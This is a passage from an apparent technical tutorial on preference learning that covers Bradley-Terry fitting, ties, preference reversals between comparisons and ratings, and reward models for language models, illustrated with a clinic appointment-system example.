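To fit the weights, the analyst asks how probable the director's actual answers would be under each possible set of weights, and picks the set that makes them most probable. If her answers are independent, this probability, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) writes out the Thurstone version for a utility over several metrics, as a product of Φ terms. For Bradley-Terry it is easier to work with the logarithm. Writing β for the weights divided by σ, and numbering the answers k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

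log L(β) = −Σ_k log(1 + exp(−β·d_k))

where β·d_k stands for β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ in answer k. The weights and σ appear only as a ratio, so doubling them all changes nothing. The data can identify β, meaning that unlimited answers would pin it down, but nothing beyond it. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, what is left over gives σ. Whether utilities on the resulting scale really measure strength of preference is a separate question.

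This function is easy to maximise because it is concave. Along any straight line through the space of possible weights, each term curves downwards or is flat, and the same is true of their sum. There are no false summits, so a program that keeps climbing will reach the maximum from any starting point, if there is one. The slope is simple too:

slope = Σ_k (1 − P_k) d_k

Each answer shifts the weights towards the metrics on which the chosen bundle is better, and the shift is larger when the current weights make that answer less probable. Shah and colleagues note that fitting the Thurstone version is also a convex problem, which means that its log-likelihood is concave.

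Concavity still holds if each metric has its own curve, as long as that curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions, because the utility is still linear in the weights. It generally doesn't hold for neural networks or products of metrics.

### A worked fit for the clinic

Suppose the director's true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), σ is 0.1, and she compares C with each of the other three systems.

| Comparison | Difference between bundles | Utility gap | Chance of picking C |
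|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | (0.6, 0.2, −0.7) | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| C and A | (0.1, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| C and B | (0.4, −0.2, −0.4) | 0.06 | 0.65 |

An analyst who knew these probabilities exactly could recover the weights with school algebra. The log-odds are 2.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so

0.6β₁ + 0.2β₂ − 0.7β₃ = 2.2
0.1β₁ + 0.3β₂ − 0.3β₃ = 0.8
0.4β₁ − 0.2β₂ − 0.4β₃ = 0.6

The solution is β = (5, 3, 2). Dividing by the total of 10 gives back the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with σ = 0.1.

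In practice, the analyst sees only a limited number of answers. Suppose the director answers each question ten times, independently, and picks C nine times against D, seven against A and six against B. With three questions and three unknowns, the most likely β matches these proportions exactly. The log-odds become 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, which gives β = (5.7, 3.7, 2.8) and weights of about (0.47, 0.31, 0.23), close to the true values.

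If a climbing program starts with every weight at zero, it predicts five wins in each row. The actual wins exceed this by four, two and one, which gives a slope of (3.0, 1.2, −3.8). The first step therefore makes the weight on savings negative, because C saves the least money and keeps winning. Concavity guarantees that later steps correct this and reach the same answer.

Suppose one of the thirty answers had gone the other way, so that C beat B five times instead of six. The estimate would become (0.43, 0.29, 0.28). Savings would then matter almost as much as urgent cases, and C would no longer lead B. The fit is this sensitive because C is faster and saves less in all three questions, so a higher weight on savings can largely offset a higher weight on speed. Other pairs would separate these two weights better.

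This problem is partly visible in the likelihood. The original thirty answers are only 5% less likely under the true weights than under the best-fitting ones, so they hardly distinguish between the two. Under equal weights with the same σ, the answers are about 60 times less likely than under the true weights. Analysts should therefore report the range of weights that fit nearly as well as the best estimate, because that estimate alone looks more precise than it is.

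### When the answer is "too close to call"

Thurstone's law and the original Bradley-Terry model both require a choice in every comparison. A director who cannot decide between A and B may object to choosing, and forcing her to choose discards the information that the two are close.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe two ways to include ties. The crude one counts a tie as half a win for each side. This breaks the assumption that every answer is a win or a loss, but can work well if the aim is only to estimate the strengths. The other, which Davidson proposed in 1970, makes a tie a third outcome:

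P(tie between C and B) = ν√(π_Cπ_B) / (π_C + π_B + ν√(π_Cπ_B))

The extra parameter ν measures how readily the stakeholder calls ties, and it is estimated from the data along with the other parameters. Ties are most likely between systems with equal utility. When the stakeholder does choose one system over the other, the odds are the same as in the model without ties. If ν is 1, the director would call a tie between C and B 32% of the time and between C and D 23% of the time. The second figure seems high for two systems so far apart in utility, and a smaller ν would lower both.

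In a different approach, also due to Luce, the director states a preference only if the utility gap exceeds a threshold δ, the "just noticeable difference". With δ = 0.07, and ignoring noise, she would state no preference between A and B (a gap of 0.02) or between B and C (0.06), but she would prefer C to A (0.08). A model without a threshold would treat this pattern as a contradiction. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) builds the threshold into the likelihood by treating each tie as a limit on how far apart two utilities can be. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) lets the threshold vary at random, so near-equal bundles are likely to tie but need not.

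### When the answers are perfectly consistent

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of β for a stakeholder who never contradicts herself. Suppose the director answers the three questions once each and picks C every time. Under the true β of (5, 3, 2), the likelihood of these answers is 0.90 × 0.69 × 0.65, or 0.40. Doubling β raises it to 0.63, and multiplying β by ten raises it to 0.997. Scaling β up always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The estimated noise shrinks towards zero, and a program searching for the best fit runs until it reaches its step limit.

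Statisticians call this separation. In the version with one value per option, it happens when the options can be split into two groups so that every comparison between the groups favored the same group. Butler and Whelan give a way to detect it before fitting, by following chains of wins from one option to another. In the version with weights, it happens when some set of weights is consistent with every answer and doesn't predict ties for all of them. Separation is quite likely with one careful stakeholder who answers a dozen different questions once each. Bradley remarked that such problems are "not usually encountered in applications", but he had in mind taste tests with hundreds of answers.

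Even with the scale fixed, many sets of weights can fit the same noise-free answers, because the answers give only inequalities. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, C is the best of the four systems whenever the weights fall within a four-sided region with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.75, 0, 0.25), (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) and (0.33, 0.67, 0). Within this region, the weight on speed can be anything from a third to 1. Picking one set of weights requires something besides the answers.

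Bayesian methods do this with a prior, which specifies how plausible each set of weights was before the director answered anything. If every set of non-negative weights was equally plausible, the three answers rule out the sets outside the region and leave those inside it equally plausible. The average of the remaining sets is about (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). This is some way from the true weights, but it is a single estimate, and the size of the region shows how uncertain it is. When the model includes noise, the prior also keeps the estimated scale from growing without limit.

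A careless prior can leave a weight with the wrong sign. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each element of β, which penalises large values and keeps the problem concave. With these three answers, the best estimate under this prior gives savings a negative weight, however wide the bell curve is, because C won every time while saving less money. The prior doesn't include the assumption that saving money is good, so the analyst has to add it.

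### More flexible utility functions

A linear utility cannot represent a director for whom the value of faster access depends on the savings. Gaussian processes can. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, which makes the utilities of any set of bundles jointly normal. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) gives the usual rule for how closely two utilities are related:

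κ(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the bundles, a sets how much utility varies overall, and ℓ sets how quickly it can change. If ℓ is 0.3, the utilities of A and C have a prior correlation of 0.35, while those of C and D, which are much further apart, are almost uncorrelated. An answer about one bundle therefore helps to estimate the utility of nearby bundles but helps little with distant ones.

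Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this prior with Thurstone's Φ likelihood. Given the stakeholder's answers, the distribution of utilities is no longer normal, so they approximated it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Lin and colleagues use the same method.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the approach with a single metric, the temperature of a home. Their imaginary occupant has three favourite temperatures, for exercising, working and relaxing, so a linear utility function could not represent her preferences. After 19 noise-free comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, the model's estimates were too uncertain to show whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she did, although she had never compared the two. The model's uncertainty also shows where another question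 would help. But a flexible function usually needs more answers than a linear one, and the computing time for the basic method grows with the cube of the size of the dataset.

Like the careless prior, an ordinary Gaussian process doesn't require utility to rise as a metric improves. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, by Wang, Branke and Poloczek, builds this requirement into a neural network. The network passes the metrics through layers of weighted sums, and an exponential function makes every weight positive, so raising a metric can never lower the predicted utility. The paper trains eight such networks from different starting points and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree.

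Their training rule differs from the likelihoods above. It charges a penalty when the chosen bundle is not ahead by a set margin, and no penalty once it is:

loss = max(0, 1 − α(u_chosen − u_rejected))

where α is a positive number that the training also adjusts. For a tie, the loss is the size of the gap between the two utilities. Because the loss can reach exactly zero, perfectly consistent answers do not drive the scale to infinity. But it no longer comes from a model of how often the stakeholder errs.

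Wang and colleagues tested the method on six design problems with simulated stakeholders. The networks led to better designs than a Gaussian process did, even without the positive weights, so monotonicity explains only part of the advantage. Another part came from a rule that stakeholders could compare only outcomes already observed, which hurt the Gaussian process. A linear model did slightly better than the networks when the true utility was linear, and worse on the other problems.

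A compromise is to give each metric its own rising curve and multiply the curves together, as Dewancker and colleagues do. After ten randomly chosen comparisons per metric, their fitted function's ranking of 10,000 new bundles had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking when the simulated user's utility was a weighted sum of two metrics. The correlation was only 0.29 when the user wanted to minimise one metric subject to firm limits on two others. The simulated user reported a tie whenever both bundles broke a limit, which probably happened in most random pairs, so the answers carried little information.

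### The same likelihood in language models

Developers of language models use Bradley-Terry on a much larger scale. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number r. The standard training loss for one comparison is

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, with r in place of u/σ. Minimising the sum of the losses is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood used to estimate the director's weights. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the preference models in this field resemble those for ordinary objects, and Hamilton and colleagues list language models among the main uses of Bradley-Terry, alongside chess and wine tasting.

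The main difference is that the reward model is not given metrics. It is a neural network that takes the text as input and must learn which features of an answer people care about. This loss is convex when utility is linear, but not in a network's parameters, so two training runs can produce different reward models. Separation also recurs, because a network large enough to order every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by spreading the rewards further apart, unless the developers stop training early or penalise large values.

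## Do comparisons and scores reveal the same preferences?

In many experiments, people consistently favour one option under one question format and a different option under another. Random utility models don't explain this pattern if they treat all variation in a stakeholder's answers as noise around one true utility function. Under that assumption, the director's scores and her comparisons would lead to the same weights, and the format would affect only how many answers the analyst needed. Collecting more answers in one format doesn't remove the discrepancy, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the weights for that format.

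Switching from scores to comparisons means the director sees two bundles at a time instead of one, and picks between them instead of giving a number. Psychologists have tested these changes separately and found that either can reverse people's preferences.

### Seeing one option or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students said what they would pay for each dictionary, while others saw and priced only one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary (p < 0.001). Among students who saw only one, the smaller dictionary got higher offers, though the evidence for this difference alone is weak (p = 0.1). The change between the two conditions was statistically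 significant (p < 0.001).

All the students answered in dollars, so the reversal must have come from whether they saw one dictionary or both. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation. Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Students who see one dictionary therefore go mostly by the cover, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

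In another of Hsee's experiments, students set a salary for a programmer who would use an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered averages of $26,800 and $32,700, respectively. The offers changed most for the experienced candidate, because students found it hard to judge 70 programs without the other candidate's 10 for comparison.

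Separate evaluation can even favour an option that is worse in every way that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dishes separately valued 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but the preference reversed when people saw both sets. Separate evaluation can also make people ignore a metric almost entirely. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey that asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A utility function fitted to those answers would give the number of birds saved almost no weight, though the respondents might well have cared about the difference if they had seen all three numbers.

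A metric is easier to judge on its own when people know its range. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs. Half of the 202 students also learned that distortion on most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average price students were willing to pay.

| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
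|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preference reversed. With it, students preferred the better sound whether they saw one player or two.

The clinic's scales from 0 to 1 give the director the same kind of help, provided she knows what the two ends stand for. But the range has to be realistic, because it also affects how large a difference seems. Hsee and colleagues expect two applicants' test scores of 590 and 610 to seem further apart to someone who believes scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800. An analyst who shortened the scale for savings could therefore make the director's scores more sensitive to each pound saved.

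### Choosing an option or giving a number

Preferences can also reverse when people see both options throughout. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares choosing with matching, in which a person adjusts one option until it is as good as the other. In one of its problems, as Hsee and colleagues describe it, two candidates were being considered for a production engineer job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and Candidate B scored 78 and 91. When people had to choose, most took A.

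Other participants saw the same two candidates with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. If B's human relations score was missing and a participant wrote 85, her answer implied that she would prefer B, whose actual score was 91. The typical answer implied a preference for B.

Under a linear utility function, the two groups' answers imply different weights. A leads by 8 points on technical skill and B by 15 on human relations, so choosing A implies that a point of technical skill is worth more than 15/8, or about 1.9, points of human relations. If the two weights sum to 1, choosing A implies a weight above 0.65 for technical skill, while the matching answers imply a weight below 0.65.

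Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings fall between choice and matching. They also found the effect in other tasks. Judgements of which option is better, and how strongly it is preferred, resembled choice, while judgements of what an option is worth in money resembled matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the effect comes from the goal of each task. People can tell two options apart by looking at the most important attribute, but to make two options equal they must work out how much of one attribute makes up for another.

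If the director cares most about speed, her comparisons will probably give speed more weight than her scores would, and the difference from matching will probably be even larger. The usual check on a fitted utility function, how well it predicts held-out comparisons, won't reveal this because those comparisons overweight speed in the same way.

The best-known reversals of this kind involve gambles. A 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 are worth the same on average. People tend to choose the likely win in such pairs, but ask for more money to give up the unlikely one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott studied it further in 1979. According to Hsee and colleagues, the standard explanation is compatibility, which means that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the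 answer. A person naming a price in dollars therefore pays more attention to the dollar prize. By the same logic, asking the director to value each appointment system in money would inflate the weight on savings.

Scores can also disagree with each other. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate how attractive gambles were and state a buying price for them, and the two methods ranked the gambles differently. They argued that people combine the information differently for each kind of answer, and that their data contradicted the theory of Tversky and colleagues, in which only the weights change. Whichever explanation is right, an analyst who collects scores still has to decide what they should measure.

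### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

Developers of language models also choose between scores and comparisons when they collect feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers, and separately asked which of two answers was better, with "equal" allowed. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged them. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into rankings and reported that these disagreed with the direct comparisons in about 60% of cases.

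| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other didn't, which is unsurprising when answers of similar quality are scored on a seven-point scale. The two formats produced opposite preferences in only 14% of the human cases and 9% of the GPT-3.5 cases.

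Ordinary noise could account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's rankings matched the majority view of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the human column of the table the same way gives 63.1%, so the two formats agreed with each other about as well as people using a single format did. The comparison is rough because a majority of three is less noisy than one person, but it means the 60% figure is not good evidence that the format changes what people prefer.

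Their second experiment is more informative. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of Alpaca's 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 45.1% for the rankings-trained model's. When people rated the answers, the gains over Alpaca alone were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the rankings-trained one. Training on rankings therefore looked clearly better when people compared answers directly, but no better when they rated them. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so this result is only suggestive, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

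In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer's style could sway four open language models from the Llama and Qwen families that were acting as judges. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the rejected answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its factual content, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since the questions were open-ended and tone can matter in a conversation.

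In a stricter test, the judges were supposed to consider only formatting, which a program could check. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges scored them equally 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and tended to favour the restyled answer.

The scores were sensitive enough to register real differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer broke one or more of the instructions. When neither answer had been restyled, both comparisons and scores generally identified the better one. When the worse answer was made to sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed accurate.

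The evaluability effect seems to make comparison less reliable here. Seeing two answers together draws attention to their tone, just as seeing two dictionaries together draws attention to their number of entries, but tone shouldn't matter to the judgment and the number of entries should. It is less clear that people would be misled as often as these models were. A bundle of three numbers also has no tone to distract the director, though she could still be swayed by a supplier's name or by a listed metric that she doesn't really care about.

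### Using both kinds of answer

An analyst who has both scores and comparisons can fit one utility function to all of them. Suppose the director gives bundle i a score of s_i, which equals a + b·u(x_i) plus normal noise with standard deviation τ. The constants a and b translate utility into her personal scale. For a given τ, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_k log P(answer k) − Σ_i (s_i − a − b·u(x_i))²/(2τ²)

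where the first sum is the log-likelihood of her comparisons. The second sum penalises weights that fail to reproduce her scores, and a smaller τ makes the scores count for more. Developers could train a reward model in much the same way. Bansal and colleagues used a squared-error loss for ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for rankings, in separate models, but nothing prevents a developer from adding the two losses together in one.

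Comparisons and scores can each supply information the other lacks. A comparison can separate two bundles that both scored 6 out of 7. Scores retain information about ties, whereas Bansal and colleagues had to drop every "equal" pair from their rankings because the loss couldn't use them, which removed 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons.

But the formula assumes that the same u produces both kinds of answer, which the experiments above give reason to doubt. Suppose the director's comparisons imply weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), while her scores imply (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) because speed stands out less when she looks at one system at a time. C is the best system under the comparison weights, at 0.70 against 0.64 for B, but B is the best under the score weights, at 0.69 against 0.61 for C. Averaging the weights puts B ahead by 0.01, so the recommendation could depend on how many answers of each kind she gave.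 Fitting the comparisons and scores separately first is safer. If the weights differ by more than noise would explain, the analyst should find out why before combining them.

### Which format is right?

The main argument for comparison is that it lets people use information they would otherwise ignore. With the dishes, people favored the better set when they evaluated both together, but the worse set when they evaluated each separately. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The biggest difference in how they had decided was whether they had considered alternatives. This also supports comparison, but only weakly, because people may remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

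The case against comparisons is that people choose between options side by side but then live with only one. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two loudspeakers at the same price, one slightly better sounding but ugly. In the shop, a buyer can hear the difference and may choose the ugly one. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, but she sees the speaker every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that evaluating options jointly leads people to mispredict how they will feel and so choose badly. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that the experiments don't settle whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable.

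For a stakeholder judging metrics, the answer depends on why each metric matters. The loudspeaker argument applies to metrics that matter only through how someone experiences them, such as how pleasant the clinic's booking website is to use. If patients can't tell two websites apart without seeing both, the director shouldn't pay much for the better one, and ratings from patients who have used only one would be a better guide than her own comparison. But seeing an urgent case too late harms the patient, and saving money benefits the clinic, whether or not anyone compares the clinic with another. Differences in these metrics are worth acting on even when they are hard to appreciate in isolation, so the director should see the bundles side by side.

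Neither argument shows whether choosing or matching gives the right weight to the most important metric, since people see both options in both tasks. The analyst can check this by giving the director a comparison in which speed should not determine her choice. Suppose one system is better by 0.02 on speed and worse by 0.5 on urgent cases, with equal savings. With weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.3 on urgent cases, the difference in speed adds 0.01 to its utility and the difference on urgent cases subtracts 0.15. If she picks the faster system, the analyst should point out what she is giving up and ask whether she means it.

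## Can choices show how much better one outcome is than another?

Calling a gain of 0.01 in utility small and a loss of 0.15 large assumes that the fitted function measures how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. If the director picks C over B, that single choice doesn't show whether she prefers it by a little or a lot.

Even if the director compared every possible pair of bundles without a mistake, the analyst would learn only how she ranks them, not how much better one is than another. Any increasing transformation of her utility function would fit her answers equally well.

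This matters when results are uncertain, but not for choosing among A, B, C and D, because C is the best option however far ahead it is. Suppose a supplier offers a fifth system that has a 70% chance of performing like C and a 30% chance of performing like D. The director's utilities are 0.70 for C and 0.48 for D, so the new system's average utility is 0.634, just below B's 0.64. But if the analyst had used 4, 3, 2 and 1 for C, B, A and D, which gives the same order, the new system would average 3.1 and beat B's 3. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that ordinal utility functions do not generally capture preferences between actions with uncertain results.

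In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, Debreu (1983) studied three situations in which cardinal utility can arise: when options are gambles, when choices are random, and when options have several independent components. A multi-metric outcome has several components, so trade-offs between metrics are a natural place to start.

### Reading size from trade-offs

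Suppose the director's utility is additive, and savings stay the same throughout. The analyst picks two levels of urgent cases seen in time, p = 70% and q = 80%, and a starting wait of a₀ = 60 days. He then looks for the wait a₁ at which (a₁, p) is exactly as good as (a₀, q). In other words, how much shorter must the wait be to make up for the drop from 80% to 70%? If the answer is 52 days, then

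v₁(52 days) + v₂(70%) = v₁(60 days) + v₂(80%)

and so

v₁(52 days) − v₁(60 days) = v₂(80%) − v₂(70%)

The next question starts from 52 days and uses the same two levels of urgent cases. If the director finds (42 days, 70%) as good as (52 days, 80%), then v₁(42 days) − v₁(52 days) also equals v₂(80%) − v₂(70%). Cutting the wait from 60 days to 52 is therefore worth the same to her as cutting it from 52 to 42, although nobody asked her how much she valued either improvement. Measurement theorists call a series of waits found this way a standard sequence.

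| Wait with 80% of urgent cases in time | Equally good wait with 70% | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 52 days | 8 |
| 52 days | 42 days | 10 |
| 42 days | 29 days | 13 |
| 29 days | 11 days | 18 |

Each row adds the same amount of utility, so cutting the wait from 60 days to 29 is worth three times as much as cutting it from 29 to 11. The analyst can draw v₁ through these points, and can get a finer curve by choosing p and q closer together.

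The analyst can find the matching waits from the director's choices, without asking her to name them. The analyst offers her (60 days, 80%) against (55 days, 70%), then against (50 days, 70%), and narrows the range to the wait at which her choice flips. Finding the right day out of 60 takes about six choices. But if the analyst settles on 50 days in the first row instead of 52, that error carries into every later row.

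R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed the same idea in 1964 and called it conjoint measurement. The method requires a consistent ranking and independence between the metrics. There must also be a wait that balances each question. That requirement fails once the scale runs out, which would probably happen after 11 days in the table. Finally, no metric can be infinitely more important than another. A director who would never accept one more late urgent case, however short the wait became, could not answer even the first question.

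With only two metrics, the director's choices must also pass a test that Debreu describes with a hexagon if an additive utility is to fit them. Suppose she finds (60 days, 92%) as good as (52 days, 80%). Going from 80% to 92% is then worth one step in days, so she must also find (52 days, 92%) as good as (42 days, 80%). If she clearly prefers one of these two, no additive function fits her choices. The bundles in this test form a hexagon around (52 days, 80%) when plotted. With three or more metrics that matter to her, independence guarantees that her choices pass.

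Comparisons determine even more if the utility is linear. Unlimited error-free comparisons of varied bundles would determine the ratios between its weights, and therefore the threefold difference between the gap from B to C and the gap from A to B. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* how much structure matters in a related problem. They study reward functions that score each step an AI system takes and add up the scores. In some environments, error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour determine these rewards except for their scale, but in others they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

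The steps are equal in value under the additive function, but not under every function that ranks the bundles in the same order. The exponential of an additive utility, for example, multiplies the metrics' contributions instead of adding them, which makes the steps unequal, yet it predicts the same choices between guaranteed bundles. The director could therefore accept every row of the table and still refuse to swap a guaranteed wait of 52 days for an even chance of 60 or 42. Trade-offs show which guaranteed bundle she should choose, but predicting her choices between gambles requires a further assumption.

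### Reading size from inconsistency

Inconsistent answers may also show how much better one outcome is than another. A director who never erred would pick C over both B and D every time, so her answers would not show which gap was larger. If she picks C 65% of the time against B and 90% of the time against D, the gap between C and D is more than three times the gap between C and B under the Bradley-Terry model.

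Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, noisy comparisons can identify a reward function more precisely than perfect ones. They also warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Suppose the director always knows which system she prefers but misreads one question in ten. She then picks her preferred system 90% of the time however large the gap is, so the frequencies don't show the size of the gap. An analyst with enough repeated answers could detect this particular problem. If C beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats A at 9 to 1, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A at 81 to 1, but her actual odds would still be 9 to 1.

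Without any assumption about the noise, frequencies don't even reveal which option is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state this as a formal result, though they say that specialists already knew it. As a simple illustration, suppose the director's view of two systems, x and y, changes with her mood. On 70% of days x seems better by 1 unit. On the other 30%, when she is worried about money, x seems worse by 4 units. She picks x on most days, but the average difference is

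0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

so x has the lower mean utility. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry would both put x ahead, because they assume that noise is symmetric, with large swings against x no more common than equally large swings in its favour.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which lopsided noise arises naturally. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α reflects her taste for risk. It varies between occasions and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. She takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble's utility is at most 0.83 lower than the sure payment's, when α is 0.4, and as much as 2.31 higher, when α is 1.4. On average, the gamble's utility is about 0.05 higher.

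It is debatable whether the mean is the right summary. The large negative differences should count in full if the director's worries about money reflect real risks that she forgets on other days, but her usual choice may be the better guide if those worries are passing irritation. Choices alone can't show whether the noise is symmetric, because they reveal only which option she preferred at each moment, not by how much. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of risky choices in which the data favored alternatives to expected utility theory when the noise was assumed to be equally large for every choice, but not when it was allowed to vary. Similar arithmetic applies to differences between people, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that choice probabilities cannot reliably identify the option with the highest total welfare unless they rise linearly with utility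 gaps.

Frequencies can also mislead because some pairs are easier to judge than others. A's utility is 0.09 higher than that of the dominated bundle (0.7, 0.4, 0.3), so Bradley-Terry with σ = 0.1 predicts that the director would pick A 71% of the time. But she would surely pick A almost every time, because the dominance is easy to see. An analyst who inferred the utility gap from that frequency would conclude that it was larger than the 0.22 gap between C and D.

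Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a starker example with answers from language models. In one pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would pick each answer. The estimated sizes of the improvements then come from the model's assumptions and from people's choices in other pairs.

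### Comparisons that leave out the trade-off

Developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, whatever the noise, no algorithm that has only such comparisons can always select the developer's favorite among the available models.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and Model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but the first prefers Model 1 because she cares more about medicine, and the second prefers Model 2 because he cares more about poetry. Their comparisons of the answers are identical, so any algorithm that sees only these comparisons must recommend the same model to both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

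Training does involve trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The data contained no information about which prompts mattered more.

However, the theorem covers only data in which nobody compares whole models. For the clinic, this would be like asking the director whether 0.9 is better than 0.5 on speed, and whether 0.9 is better than 0.7 on urgent cases. She would say yes to both whatever her weights were. But her choice between B and C would depend on her weights, because B is better on urgent cases and savings while C is better on speed. In the proof, too, a single ordinal answer from each developer about which whole model they prefer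 would be enough.

The theorem is therefore not a reason to avoid comparing complete bundles. Whitfill and Slocum avoid whole-model comparisons mainly because a person might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. But a director can read three numbers for each system in a few seconds.

Suppose a stakeholder manages two clinics and compares systems only within each. She prefers C to B for the adult clinic and B to A for the children's clinic, but can afford only one of these improvements. Her answers don't show which to choose unless the analyst assumes that the same utility function applies to both clinics. Otherwise, she would have to compare plans that cover both.

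### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring willingness to pay as a remedy. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labellers picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In part of the data, they gave its value relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. They reported anecdotally that giving these values as well took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

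A reward model can then learn from the stated amounts directly. If w is the amount for moving from answer y to answer y′, training minimises the sum of

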